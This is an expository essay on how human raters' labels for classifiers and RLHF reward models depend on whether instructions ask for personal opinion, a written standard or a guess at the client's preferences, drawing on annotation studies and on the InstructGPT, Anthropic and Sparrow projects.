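# Descriptive and prescriptive annotation instructions, and raters who guess the client's preferred answer

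## What raters are asked and how their answers reach a model

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge text. A rater might decide whether a social media post is hateful, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Each judgment a rater records is a label. A moral label records that a text, an act or an AI reply is right, wrong, harmful, hateful or acceptable.

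Developers train two kinds of system on such labels. A classifier sorts new texts into categories, such as posts that a platform should remove and posts that it can leave up. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible replies, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both systems learn from the texts and labels without the raters' reasons, so if raters answered a different question from the one they were asked, the systems learn to predict answers to that different question.

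### From the client's instructions to a reward model

The client is the organisation that orders the labels and decides which ones to accept. It often buys them through a vendor, a platform or outsourcing firm that recruits the raters and usually runs quality control. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the client and vendor settle the contract and then agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. Lambert writes that a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the client expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters may therefore still be working out what the client wants while they produce labels.

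*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. They picked people who did well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful text. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room. The operation has since grown, and OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for the vendor Mercor.

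In some tasks, raters score a single reply. More often, according to Lambert, they compare replies on a scale, such as one with five points running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. The InstructGPT raters also answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment.

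In the more recent Project Lily, hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from internal documents that one aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian news summary of that reporting, describes the steps. The rater reads a user's prompt, sums up in one sentence what the user wants, and compares four replies. The rater must note at least three points on which the replies fit or miss the behaviour expected of the model. The rater then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

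Next, somebody checks the raters' work. At OpenAI, some contractors review the work of other contractors. A checker can also compare a rater's labels with those of other raters, or with the correct labels for gold items, which are test items whose answers the client fixed in advance. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task.

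When several raters judge the same item, the client has to combine their labels. Suppose 14 of 20 raters prefer reply A. A majority vote records only "A" and discards the six dissenting labels. The client can instead record the share that preferred A, 70%.

The reward model learns from what is left. It assigns each reply a number, r, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability that a rater will prefer A to B:

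P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of the choices go to A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If all of them go to A, the formula would keep widening the gap, and only the model's limits and its other training examples limit it. The strength of a preference is usually discarded before training. Lambert notes that even when raters used the eight-point scale, developers kept only which reply won.

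One rater's approach can also affect many training comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine replies at a time and trained on every pair in the ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. A rater who ordered nine replies by guessing what the client preferred would have put that guess into 36 comparisons.

A language model can also do the comparing, and it is far cheaper. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for one from an AI model. Developers now use both. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company still engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise and little bias, while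 AI labels are the reverse. The low bias of human labels depends on raters making their mistakes independently, but raters who are all guessing at the same client's taste could easily err in the same direction.

### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

An instruction can ask the rater to give an opinion or to apply a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, and researchers now use these terms. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.)

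Under a descriptive instruction, raters give their own judgment, and disagreement among them counts as information. An example is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Under a prescriptive instruction, raters apply the client's written guidelines or rubric, and disagreement counts as a rater's error or a gap in that written standard. An example is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Both questions come from an experiment that compared how much raters agreed under each kind of instruction.

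Röttger and colleagues do not rank one kind of instruction above the other, since the choice depends on what the client will do with the labels. A researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech differ needs descriptive labels. An engineer at a social media company needs labels that follow the company's content policy, whatever the raters think of it. If the client never decides between the two, the labels neither show the range of opinion nor follow any one rule consistently.

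A descriptive instruction has no answer key, so a client who sees an odd label cannot easily tell an unusual belief from a misclick. Descriptive labels also need many raters per item, dozens or even hundreds, to represent a population. With a prescriptive instruction, the belief behind the labels is written down, so outsiders can read it and object. But no standard foresees every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even the most extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When the standard doesn't cover a case, raters have to use their own judgment, often without anyone recording that they did.

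Many real instructions leave it unclear which standard raters should apply. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of the InstructGPT instructions, which told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this to mean applying company policy, their own sense of those words or the standards of the community. Coyne contrasts it with clearer wording, such as "Which best fits company policy?" He suspects that vague wording may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

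### One moral item and three answers

In one example item, a user tells a chatbot that the user's mother has terminal cancer but doesn't know it yet, and that the family is wondering whether to hide it from her. Reply A advises the user to tell her, because it is her life and she may want to decide how to spend the time she has left. Reply B advises the user to hide it for now, because the news could crush her, but to answer honestly if she asks.

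People disagree about whether a physician should withhold information from a patient at a relative's request. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026) put this question to 737 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. In the patient group, which judging by the counts includes relatives, 43% agreed with withholding information and 51% disagreed. Among the general public, 28% agreed and 47% disagreed, and among clinicians, 11% agreed and 73% disagreed. A terminal diagnosis tells patients both that they have cancer and that their prognosis is poor, and respondents viewed these two disclosures differently. In the patient group, 84% wanted patients to be told they had cancer, but only 36% wanted them to be told of a poor prognosis. Among clinicians, the figures were 99% and 7%.

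*Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues in China (2026), cites a meta-analysis in which about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of family members chose to conceal it. It also cites a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which about 70% supported telling patients directly but 72% left the decision to the family in practice. What people do in a working role can differ from what they think is right, even in jobs other than labeling text.

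These surveys are about doctors and families, which is slightly different from rating a chatbot's advice. A rater might favour disclosure and still find reply A too blunt. Even so, the survey results make it hard to say that only one label for this item is correct.

One rater scores the item on a five-point scale, where 1 means A is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means B is much better. The rater could give any of three answers.

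The rater's own judgment is the answer they would give if nothing depended on matching anyone else's. If this rater thinks a frightened woman should have some peace until she asks, their own judgment is a 4.

Raters who follow the written standard may reach a different verdict. Suppose the guideline is that replies on contested family decisions should lay out the considerations and leave the choice to the user, and that two replies that break this rule equally are tied. Both A and B steer the user, so a rater who applies the guideline enters a 3, whatever they think about the mother.

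The expected answer is the one the rater believes the client or the checker will mark as correct. If a checker corrected this rater last week on a similar item, the rater may have concluded that the client likes candour, which would make the expected answer a 2, or even a 1. This is a belief about other people, so it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to cancer or the guideline, for instance because the client has no view on the question.

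Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their innate values. Raters may also give the answer they think is expected, and the harm this does depends on the instruction. If checkers apply the written standard accurately, a rater who predicts the checker's answer will mostly enter what the standard requires, so a client who gave a prescriptive instruction loses little. A client who gave a descriptive instruction wanted the rater's own rating, the 4. Entering a 2 instead misreports what the rater thinks, even if every checker would approve of it.

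The number doesn't show which of these answers the rater gave. A 2 from a rater who believes in telling patients the truth is the same entry as a 2 from a rater whose guidelines call for candour, or from one who was guessing. A written justification is of limited help, because a rater who is aiming at the expected answer has reason to write the expected justification too. Coarser scales make the answers even harder to tell apart. With only two buttons, A and B, at least two of the three answers must be the same, and often all three will be. A reward model that trains on the entry "A preferred" moves the score of reply A up and the score of reply B down by the same amount, whichever answer the rater gave.

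## How the wording of instructions changes the labels

Raters can answer from their own opinion, a written standard or a guess about what the client wants, and the wording of the instructions should push them towards one of these. Röttger and colleagues tested this by giving three groups of raters the same posts with different instructions and measuring how often the raters within each group agreed.

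### Three groups and 200 posts

The researchers recruited 60 raters in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women. Every rater labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, and earned at least £16 an hour.

The researchers chose posts that people were likely to disagree about. From an older dataset, they took only posts on which the three original raters had split two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against. They also balanced the number of men and women among their own raters, because they expected the two groups to disagree about hateful content. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher than it was in this study.

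All three groups had to imagine coming across the post on social media. The descriptive group then read, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Their instructions added that the researchers wanted their own opinions. They were also told to disregard whether they thought other people would find the post hateful, which comes close to telling them not to give the expected answer.

The prescriptive group read, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Their instructions told them to judge the post objectively and disregard their personal feelings about it, and linked to detailed guidelines.

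The control group got the same question as the prescriptive group, but with a one-sentence definition instead of the guidelines. The definition described hate speech as an abusive post that targets a protected group, such as women, or targets people for belonging to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
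| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Average agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over the 200 posts. Twenty raters make 190 pairs. If 17 of them choose one label and 3 choose the other, 139 pairs agree, or 73%, which is about the descriptive group's average. A single dissenter among 20 lowers agreement to 90%. The prescriptive group averaged more than that, so its raters must have been unanimous on many posts.

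Raters in the control group had a prescriptive question and a definition, but they agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views, and that high agreement comes from detailed guidelines.

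The control group's prompt left out the request for objective judgments and the advice to disregard personal feelings. The prescriptive group therefore had both the guidelines and this extra wording, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It seems unlikely that a sentence or two about objectivity caused most of the difference between the groups, since raters without guidelines would still have had to decide for themselves what counts as abusive.

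If a client asks whether a post "meets the criteria" and gives only a one-sentence definition, the labels will mostly reflect the raters' opinions, though the client may expect them to follow a policy. Many research datasets are similarly ambiguous. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and other abuse and found that only five closely followed either the descriptive or the prescriptive approach. Two fitted neither, including the dataset that supplied the 200 posts. Its raters had worked from a brief definition with subjective criteria such as perceived intent. The control group's results also give some support to Coyne's suspicion that vague wording lowers agreement among people who rate chatbots, although labeling tweets is a simpler job.

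### What kappa corrects for

Two raters who never read the posts would still give the same label some of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the agreement among several raters exceeds that chance level:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 when all raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Röttger and colleagues report P and κ, and rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

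Pₑ = (P − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the descriptive group, this is (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.67. It is about 0.71 for the prescriptive group and 0.68 for the control group.

Chance agreement is this high because one label was much more common than the other. Fleiss' method calculates chance agreement as if raters labeled blindly but used each category as often as the real raters did. If a share p of the labels falls in one category and the rest in the other, two blind raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an even split. A chance agreement of 0.67 implies a split of roughly 80 to 20, and 0.71 implies roughly 83 to 17, but either label could be the more common one.

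The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks because it is only 6.5 percentage points above chance. Perfect agreement would have been about 33 points above chance, and dividing 6.5 by 33 gives the kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group's agreement was about 22 points above chance, out of a possible 29.

Because of this correction, the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. The InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, almost the same as the descriptive group. But if their choices split evenly between the two replies, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be about 0.46. Comparing kappas between datasets is therefore risky, but comparing them within this experiment is safer because all three groups had similar splits.

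A low kappa indicates a problem if the client gave a prescriptive instruction. Under a descriptive instruction, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters did or how good the dataset is. A client who asked for opinions would therefore be wrong to treat a kappa of 0.20 as a failure.

Röttger and colleagues didn't test penalties for disagreeing or bonuses for matching, so their results don't show what raters do when a checker may reject their work. In their experiment, each rater was in only one group, so nobody can compare a rater's own opinion of a post with the label the same rater gave under the guidelines.

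High agreement doesn't show that raters endorsed the written standard either. The instructions told the prescriptive group to disregard their feelings, so a rater who found the guidelines absurd could have entered the same labels as one who agreed with them. High agreement also doesn't show that the raters understood the guidelines correctly, since 20 people can misread them in the same way. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline a rater applied, which would make some misreadings easier to spot. The guidelines and every rater's labels for the 200 posts are public in a repository called *annotation paradigms*, so other researchers can at least check which posts the raters disagreed on.

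### Identifying features and judging violations

Wording can also change which label most raters choose. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding out whether something breaks a rule. A client can ask raters about the facts and then apply the rule to their answers, or show raters the rule and ask whether it was broken. If judging that only requires checking the facts, both methods should give the same result.

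The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and the guidelines of an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The forum banned obscene language, threats, and negative comments about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion. The building banned dogs that were large, badly groomed, or aggressive-looking.

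For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and obtained 20 labels per item under each method from Mechanical Turk workers in the US and Canada. Under the first method, raters didn't see the rule. They marked which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a rater had marked any of them. Under the second, different raters read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their decision.

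The first method produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of the gap could arise because a rater who answers three questions has three chances to create a violation. But the raters who gave verdicts also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't be the whole explanation.

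The size of this effect varies a lot with the material. About 38% of the meals received significantly different labels under the two methods, as did 63% of the meals that raters found contentious, but only 3.5% of the forum comments. Of the four kinds of material, comments are the closest to the texts that moral labels usually describe, so the effect on such labels might be modest.

The researchers ran a third version to test whether the labels differed from the verdicts because the raters who gave verdicts knew more about the situation. An outfit can show a lot of skin for an office and very little for a nightclub, so these raters marked features after reading what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. The labels still differed from the verdicts, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose to about 10%. Smaller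 checks found no significant difference between asking about violating the rule and asking about complying with it, or between marking the features before and after the verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A mistaken verdict could harm somebody, while a mistake about a feature only misdescribes a photo. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It also doesn't fit well with the gap being smaller for clothing and comments, where a verdict reflects on a person, than for school meals.

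The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against verdicts on held-out items. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50% to 95% of it. For the forum comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on verdicts improved accuracy by about 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

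The human verdict counts as the correct answer in this test, which makes sense if the client wants to automate the decisions people would make. A client who wants a rule applied literally, with no benefit of the doubt, might prefer the labels derived from the features.

Balagopalan and colleagues use the word "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues, who use it for questions that ask for a personal view. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about a factual feature, even one that is partly a matter of opinion, and contrast these with "normative" questions about whether something breaks a rule. They write that both kinds of instruction in the earlier experiment would count as descriptive in their sense.

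| Question | In the sense of Röttger and colleagues | In the sense of Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this comment break the forum's rules? | Prescriptive, if raters have the rules | Normative |

The last two questions are similar because the rater compares a text with written criteria in both. The difference is that "break the rules" is an accusation. From here on, "descriptive" again means that raters are instructed to use their own judgment.

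Chatbot developers can also ask raters either about a reply's features or for a verdict on it. In the cancer example, the guideline was to leave the decision to the user. A rater might readily agree that reply B, which advises hiding the diagnosis for now, "pushes the user towards one option", but hesitate to say that it "violates the guideline", because it is gentle and tells the user to answer honestly if the mother asks. If the pattern from the four codes also holds for chatbot replies, which nobody in these studies tested, a developer who asks about features and works out the violations afterwards will train a stricter chatbot than one who asks raters for a verdict.

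### Rules, standards and rubrics

Prescriptive instructions also differ in how much they leave to the rater. In *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary on the working conditions of data workers, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) distinguish rule-based from standard-based instructions. The terms come from law and economics, where a "standard" is a broad principle rather than a detailed specification. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on excessive speed is a standard, since someone has to decide what counts as excessive. They argue that developers have a financial reason to write clearer instructions, because more accurate labels lead to better AI systems.

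The same three researchers, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, had tested this in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023). They asked 307 people to label 100 photos of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. One group received full rules. The entrance could have no steps, though a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres was acceptable, and any ramp had to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. A second group received incomplete rules, without the 2-centimetre limit or the handrail. The third received only a standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.

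The group with full rules labeled 85.6% of the photos correctly, compared with 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. Full rules also took slightly longer, at 2.95 seconds per photo compared with 2.56 for the standard. The incomplete rules barely improved on the standard's broad principle, which resembles the result for Röttger's control group. In both experiments, results improved substantially only when raters had detailed instructions.

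These accuracy figures need some care because one of the researchers had labeled the photos according to the full rules, so the first group's instructions were the answer key for every group. Someone in the third group who saw a usable ramp without a handrail could sensibly call the entrance barrier-free, and the researchers would count that as an error. The results fit this explanation. On entrances labeled not barrier-free in the key, the third group gave the correct label only 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the first group. The differences on barrier-free entrances were smaller. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, which made a significant difference only in the first group, the only one that had seen all the rules behind the key.

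The researchers acknowledge the objection but reply that even the raters who had the key made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that varied interpretations aren't desirable when the question is whether a wheelchair can get through a door. This reply seems fair for doorways, but on a contested moral question the same design would count a rater's own judgment as an error whenever it departed from the rules. The researchers also note that rules can be harmful where pluralism is valuable.

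More detail doesn't always produce better labels, either. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers evaluated answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or analyzing a court order. The researchers had prompted an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. On some tasks, a lawyer scored the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On others, the lawyer saw two answers at a time and picked the better one. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

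When lawyers compared answers directly, they preferred the one from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubrics, the higher-quality answer got the higher score in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is not much better than chance. This was partly because answers from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Direct comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 with the rubrics.

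Length explains a good part of this result. The higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the direct comparisons, so lawyers could have done well just by picking the longer text. To check, the researchers took 300 of their earlier pairs, replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had lawyers judge the pairs again. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

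If being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them, length would account for the whole fall in preference, and half of that fall, 13.3 percentage points, would be what length had added to the original preference. The excellent answers were originally preferred 20.3 points more often than chance, so length would account for about 66% of their advantage. This estimate is imprecise, and favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more.

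JudgmentBench is about the quality of legal work, and a lawyer who picks the better memo is giving a professional opinion, which is not quite the personal feeling that raters report under descriptive instructions. But Yang and colleagues' point about rubrics also applies to moral guidelines. Averaging the scores of more raters removes their individual mistakes, but the average settles on whatever the rubric measures, so more raters can't make up for something important that the rubric leaves out. Raters could likewise reach a kappa of 0.78 with moral guidelines that miss what the client cares about.

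## Whose judgment AI developers ask raters to give

A client may write clear instructions without having decided why the raters' answers should count. Suppose a rater would hide the terminal diagnosis from the mother, but the client's researchers would all tell her. Whether the researchers may correct the label depends on what they hired the rater to do. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for a rater, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

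### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension model, raters label cases that the client's researchers have no time to judge themselves, and they should answer as they think the researchers would. If the researchers later decide that a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it, because it was only an estimate of their own view.

On the evidence model, raters know something the client doesn't, so it would be irrational for the client to ignore them. They may know a fact, such as whether the dose in a chatbot's medical advice is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Some raters are good at judging what other people think. Others can give their own views as members of a representative sample, as in an opinion poll.

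On the authority model, the raters' decision gives the client a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the decision is correct. Coyne likens such a group to a "mini-legislature". He doubts that a lone crowdworker has this authority, but a group can acquire it if the client consents to it and picks the members at random or so that they represent the population. One objection is that the client still writes the questions and pays the raters. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. A developer could in principle do the same, but it gives up little power if it can still discard the labels.

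These roles only partly match the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive instructions. A prescriptive instruction suits extension if the client wrote the standard, and a descriptive one suits a poll or a mini-legislature. But a rater who is asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to predict other people's reactions rather than give their own judgment or apply a written standard. So a rater who predicts isn't always avoiding the task.

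Coyne works out what each role implies for four decisions a client must make. He splits the evidence model in two because facts and community beliefs need different treatment.

| Decision | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People likely to judge as the client would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | A random or representative sample |
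| Wording the question | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
| Checking labels | Agreement with the client's gold items or with other raters | Agreement with other raters | Neither check fits | Neither check fits |
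| Combining labels | Majority vote is usually enough | Majority vote is usually enough | Record the share who chose each answer | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

A majority vote suits questions of fact because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. The calculation fails if the raters are all guessing at the client's opinion and so make the same mistakes. A client studying community beliefs also needs the dissenting labels.

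Some of these roles can't be combined. Raters lose the independence that authority requires when a client picks them for agreeing with its researchers and corrects them when they disagree. Raters' judgments can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

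Extension and evidence usually conflict. An exception is what Coyne calls nested preferences, where the client wants to follow someone else's standard. If a company wants "harmful" to mean whatever the community means by it, the company should hire people who know the community, even if they don't know what the company's researchers think.

### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne describes three ways a client can go wrong if it hasn't settled on a role. One, which he calls self-defeat, happens when parts of a project work against each other. A company might want labels that reflect community standards but drop every rater who disagrees with its researchers. Or it might recruit people from many backgrounds to learn about different harms and then average their differences away.

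When instructions don't make the rater's role clear, each rater has to pick one. The client then gets a mixture of labels that it can't separate by role afterwards.

Misattribution concerns what the client tells the public. A company might say that it deferred to experts, or to a representative group, when it in fact chose raters who agreed with it and overruled them when they didn't. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term he takes from Rubel, Castro and Pham. If the chatbot later does harm, the raters seem partly responsible, although the company made nearly all the decisions. Unlike self-defeat and fragmentation, which spoil the labels, misattribution can happen even when the labels are good for their purpose.

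### Three projects from 2022

Coyne applies his scheme to published research, including projects by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. All three date from 2022 and may not match what the companies do now. The papers mostly support his readings, with some complications.

He places InstructGPT under extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers write that they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions. They also chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

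The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Coyne sees this as slightly self-defeating, because the researchers were asking about knowledge they may lack themselves. A candidate who used such knowledge to flag a remark the researchers had missed would have scored lower on agreement with them. It's hard to tell how much this mattered, since the cutoffs were soft and the final selection was subjective.

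Coyne's example of fragmentation is the InstructGPT phrase "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instructions for the final evaluation were less vague than this phrase suggests, since they defined each word with examples and explained how to trade one quality off against another. Raters were usually supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless reply, but they could prefer a much more helpful one if it was only slightly worse on the other two qualities and the task wasn't high-stakes, as medical advice is. In borderline cases, they were to choose the reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters therefore applied OpenAI's standard first and used their own preference when that standard didn't settle the case.

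All 19 raters who responded to an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is evidence against widespread confusion, although fewer than half of the raters responded. Coyne also suspects that raters may be unable to describe what is wrong with a vague instruction, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect that.

There is better evidence that the labels followed OpenAI's priorities. Raters had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore have preferred a reply in one phase and marked it down in the other without changing their mind. The researchers also told raters to reward replies that acknowledged uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why the model hedged so much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at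 a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The researchers tried a separate group of raters who hadn't been screened. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have produced a group with unusual tastes. Most people might prefer the same replies, or both groups might have had a similar idea of what OpenAI wanted, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

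OpenAI's researchers were careful not to present their raters' preferences as everyone's. They wrote that their method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They pointed out that the raters gave their preferences as part of a paid job, and that the prompts came from customers on a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. For cost reasons, only one rater labeled most comparisons, so the data couldn't have shown how opinion divides on a given reply.

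Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not test whether their judgments matched anyone else's. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

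When the researchers later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own, they agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This would be a poor result for a project that wanted extension. It is harder to judge as evidence, because the workers might have noticed things the researchers missed, or might have been careless. A large model that Anthropic trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. That could happen if the workers shared much of the researchers' view and their individual mistakes averaged out, but the researchers suspected that the 320 examples were a poor sample.

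However, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the project recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. The researchers also discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. Data collected this way may be good enough for training a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a community thinks.

The workers didn't form their views entirely on their own. Coyne describes a Slack channel for discussing hard cases and considers it self-defeating, since the researchers' judgment would dilute the workers'. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems. But they also reproduce a Slack message in which they told selected workers that they would like the model to be "appropriately humble" and suggested treating factual inaccuracy, or at least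 confident inaccuracy, as harmful. They had also told workers that "lying isn't helpful". A worker who read these messages had a fair idea of the expected answer to some questions, but workers still often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

One heading in the paper is about the many benefits of "Alignment with Human Values". A reader who saw only that heading would think the dataset reflected the values of people in general, but it came mostly from 20 people. The points under the heading concern test scores and training methods, and the researchers don't present their workers as a sample of humanity.

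DeepMind's project used the most prescriptive instructions of the three. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot called Sparrow and 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether Sparrow had. In another task, raters chose the best of several replies.

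Coyne reads the rule task as evidence, because whether a reply gives financial advice seems objective. The raters' training suggests extension as well. They first completed 5 to 10 practice tasks written by the researchers, and after each one they saw the correct answer and an explanation. For rule judgments and choices between replies, Glaese and colleagues used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. The checks used examples whose answers should have been clear to anybody who understood the task, so a rater could pass them and still disagree with the researchers on hard cases. Sparrow is perhaps best seen as a nested case, because the researchers decided what the chatbot mustn't do and relied on raters to notice when it broke those rules.

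Some of the rules still needed a moral judgment. One prohibited language that "can reasonably be considered harassment or hateful", which the researchers included to catch any hate that the other rules missed. Agreement was low on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). The raters had no say in the rules, which the researchers wrote after consulting existing studies and experts in law and other fields. The researchers acknowledged that future rules would need input from users and affected groups, and warned that other developers could use the same method to enforce harmful rules.

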